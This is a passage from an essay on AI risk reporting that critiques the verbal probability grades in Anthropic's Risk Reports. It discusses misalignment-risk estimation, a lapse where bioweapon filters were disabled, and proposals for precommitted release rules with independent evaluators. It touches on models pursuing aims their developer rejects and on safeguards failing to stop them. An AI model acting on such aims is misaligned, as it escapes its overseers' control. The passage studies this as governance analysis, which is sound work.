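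Describing probabilities in words also makes a calculation hard to follow. Mowshowitz quotes the method that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August uses to estimate the risk from *misalignment*, meaning roughly that a model acts on aims or in ways that its developer would reject. For each kind of misalignment, the method multiplies the probability that it exists by the expected harm if it does and by the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The formula is sound, but the report fills in much of it with phrases. Severe misalignment that is widespread but undetected is "very unlikely", for example, and safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from it. If a reader takes the first phrase to mean anything from 0.1% to 5%, and the second to mean that safeguards fail 30% to 50% of the time, the product could be anywhere from 0.03% to 2.5%, so the highest estimate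 would be more than 80 times the lowest.

Anthropic can reasonably argue that exact numbers would suggest more knowledge than it has. But a range such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20" would convey the uncertainty better than "very unlikely", and readers could use it.

Even though they are expressed in words, the grades have shown a change that a verdict could have hidden. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to the report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, the specific claims supported "very low", but increased uncertainty justified the higher rating. If the company had reported only whether it had crossed a distant threshold, the answer could have been "no" both times.

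Raising a rating because of uncertainty is mathematically sound. If a probability is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, the average is about 1 in 200, which is half the higher figure but about 50 times the lower one. It would still help to know how much of the increase came from evidence that the models are more dangerous and how much from less confidence in the tests, because better tests could reverse only the part that came from less confidence.

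The reports have also revealed embarrassing facts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic acknowledged in the August report that those filters had been off for eleven months, and revised its February rating. Readers of the February report had no way to discover that one of its inputs was wrong, which is a serious weakness of self-grading. But Anthropic disclosed the mistake itself, and Mowshowitz, who was skeptical of the reports at first, now thinks they reveal a lot that the company didn't have to share.

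The reports depart from Jeffrey's proposal in a more basic way. He wanted scientists to supply probabilities so that others could weigh the consequences. Under its policy, Anthropic also uses the reports to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The February report concluded that continued development passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because it kept the company in a position to do beneficial things. Readers get this conclusion without the probabilities they would need to weigh the risks themselves.

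### Probabilities with a rule attached

A developer can commit in advance to how it will act on published probabilities. It could fix the loss from each action in each state, have an evaluator publish the probability of each state, and promise to take the action with the lowest expected loss.

In the running example, the evaluator would report after result B that the system has a 96.3% chance of being harmless, 2.5% of being moderately dangerous and 1.2% of being severely dangerous. With the losses already fixed at 2 and 100, the expected loss from releasing is 1.25, so the developer has to hold the system back. To release it, the developer would have to publicly lower the loss of 100 after promising not to. The regulator in the second country could apply its own losses to the same probabilities.

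This arrangement would also make it easier to attach small responses to small changes in danger, so that crossing any one line would have smaller consequences for the developer. Its weak point is the probabilities, because a developer that can't change the losses has more reason to argue about the base rate, and a slightly lower assumed share of severe systems would be enough to permit release after B. An evaluator other than the developer should therefore set that number, and would need enough access to defend it and the right to publish it without the developer's permission.
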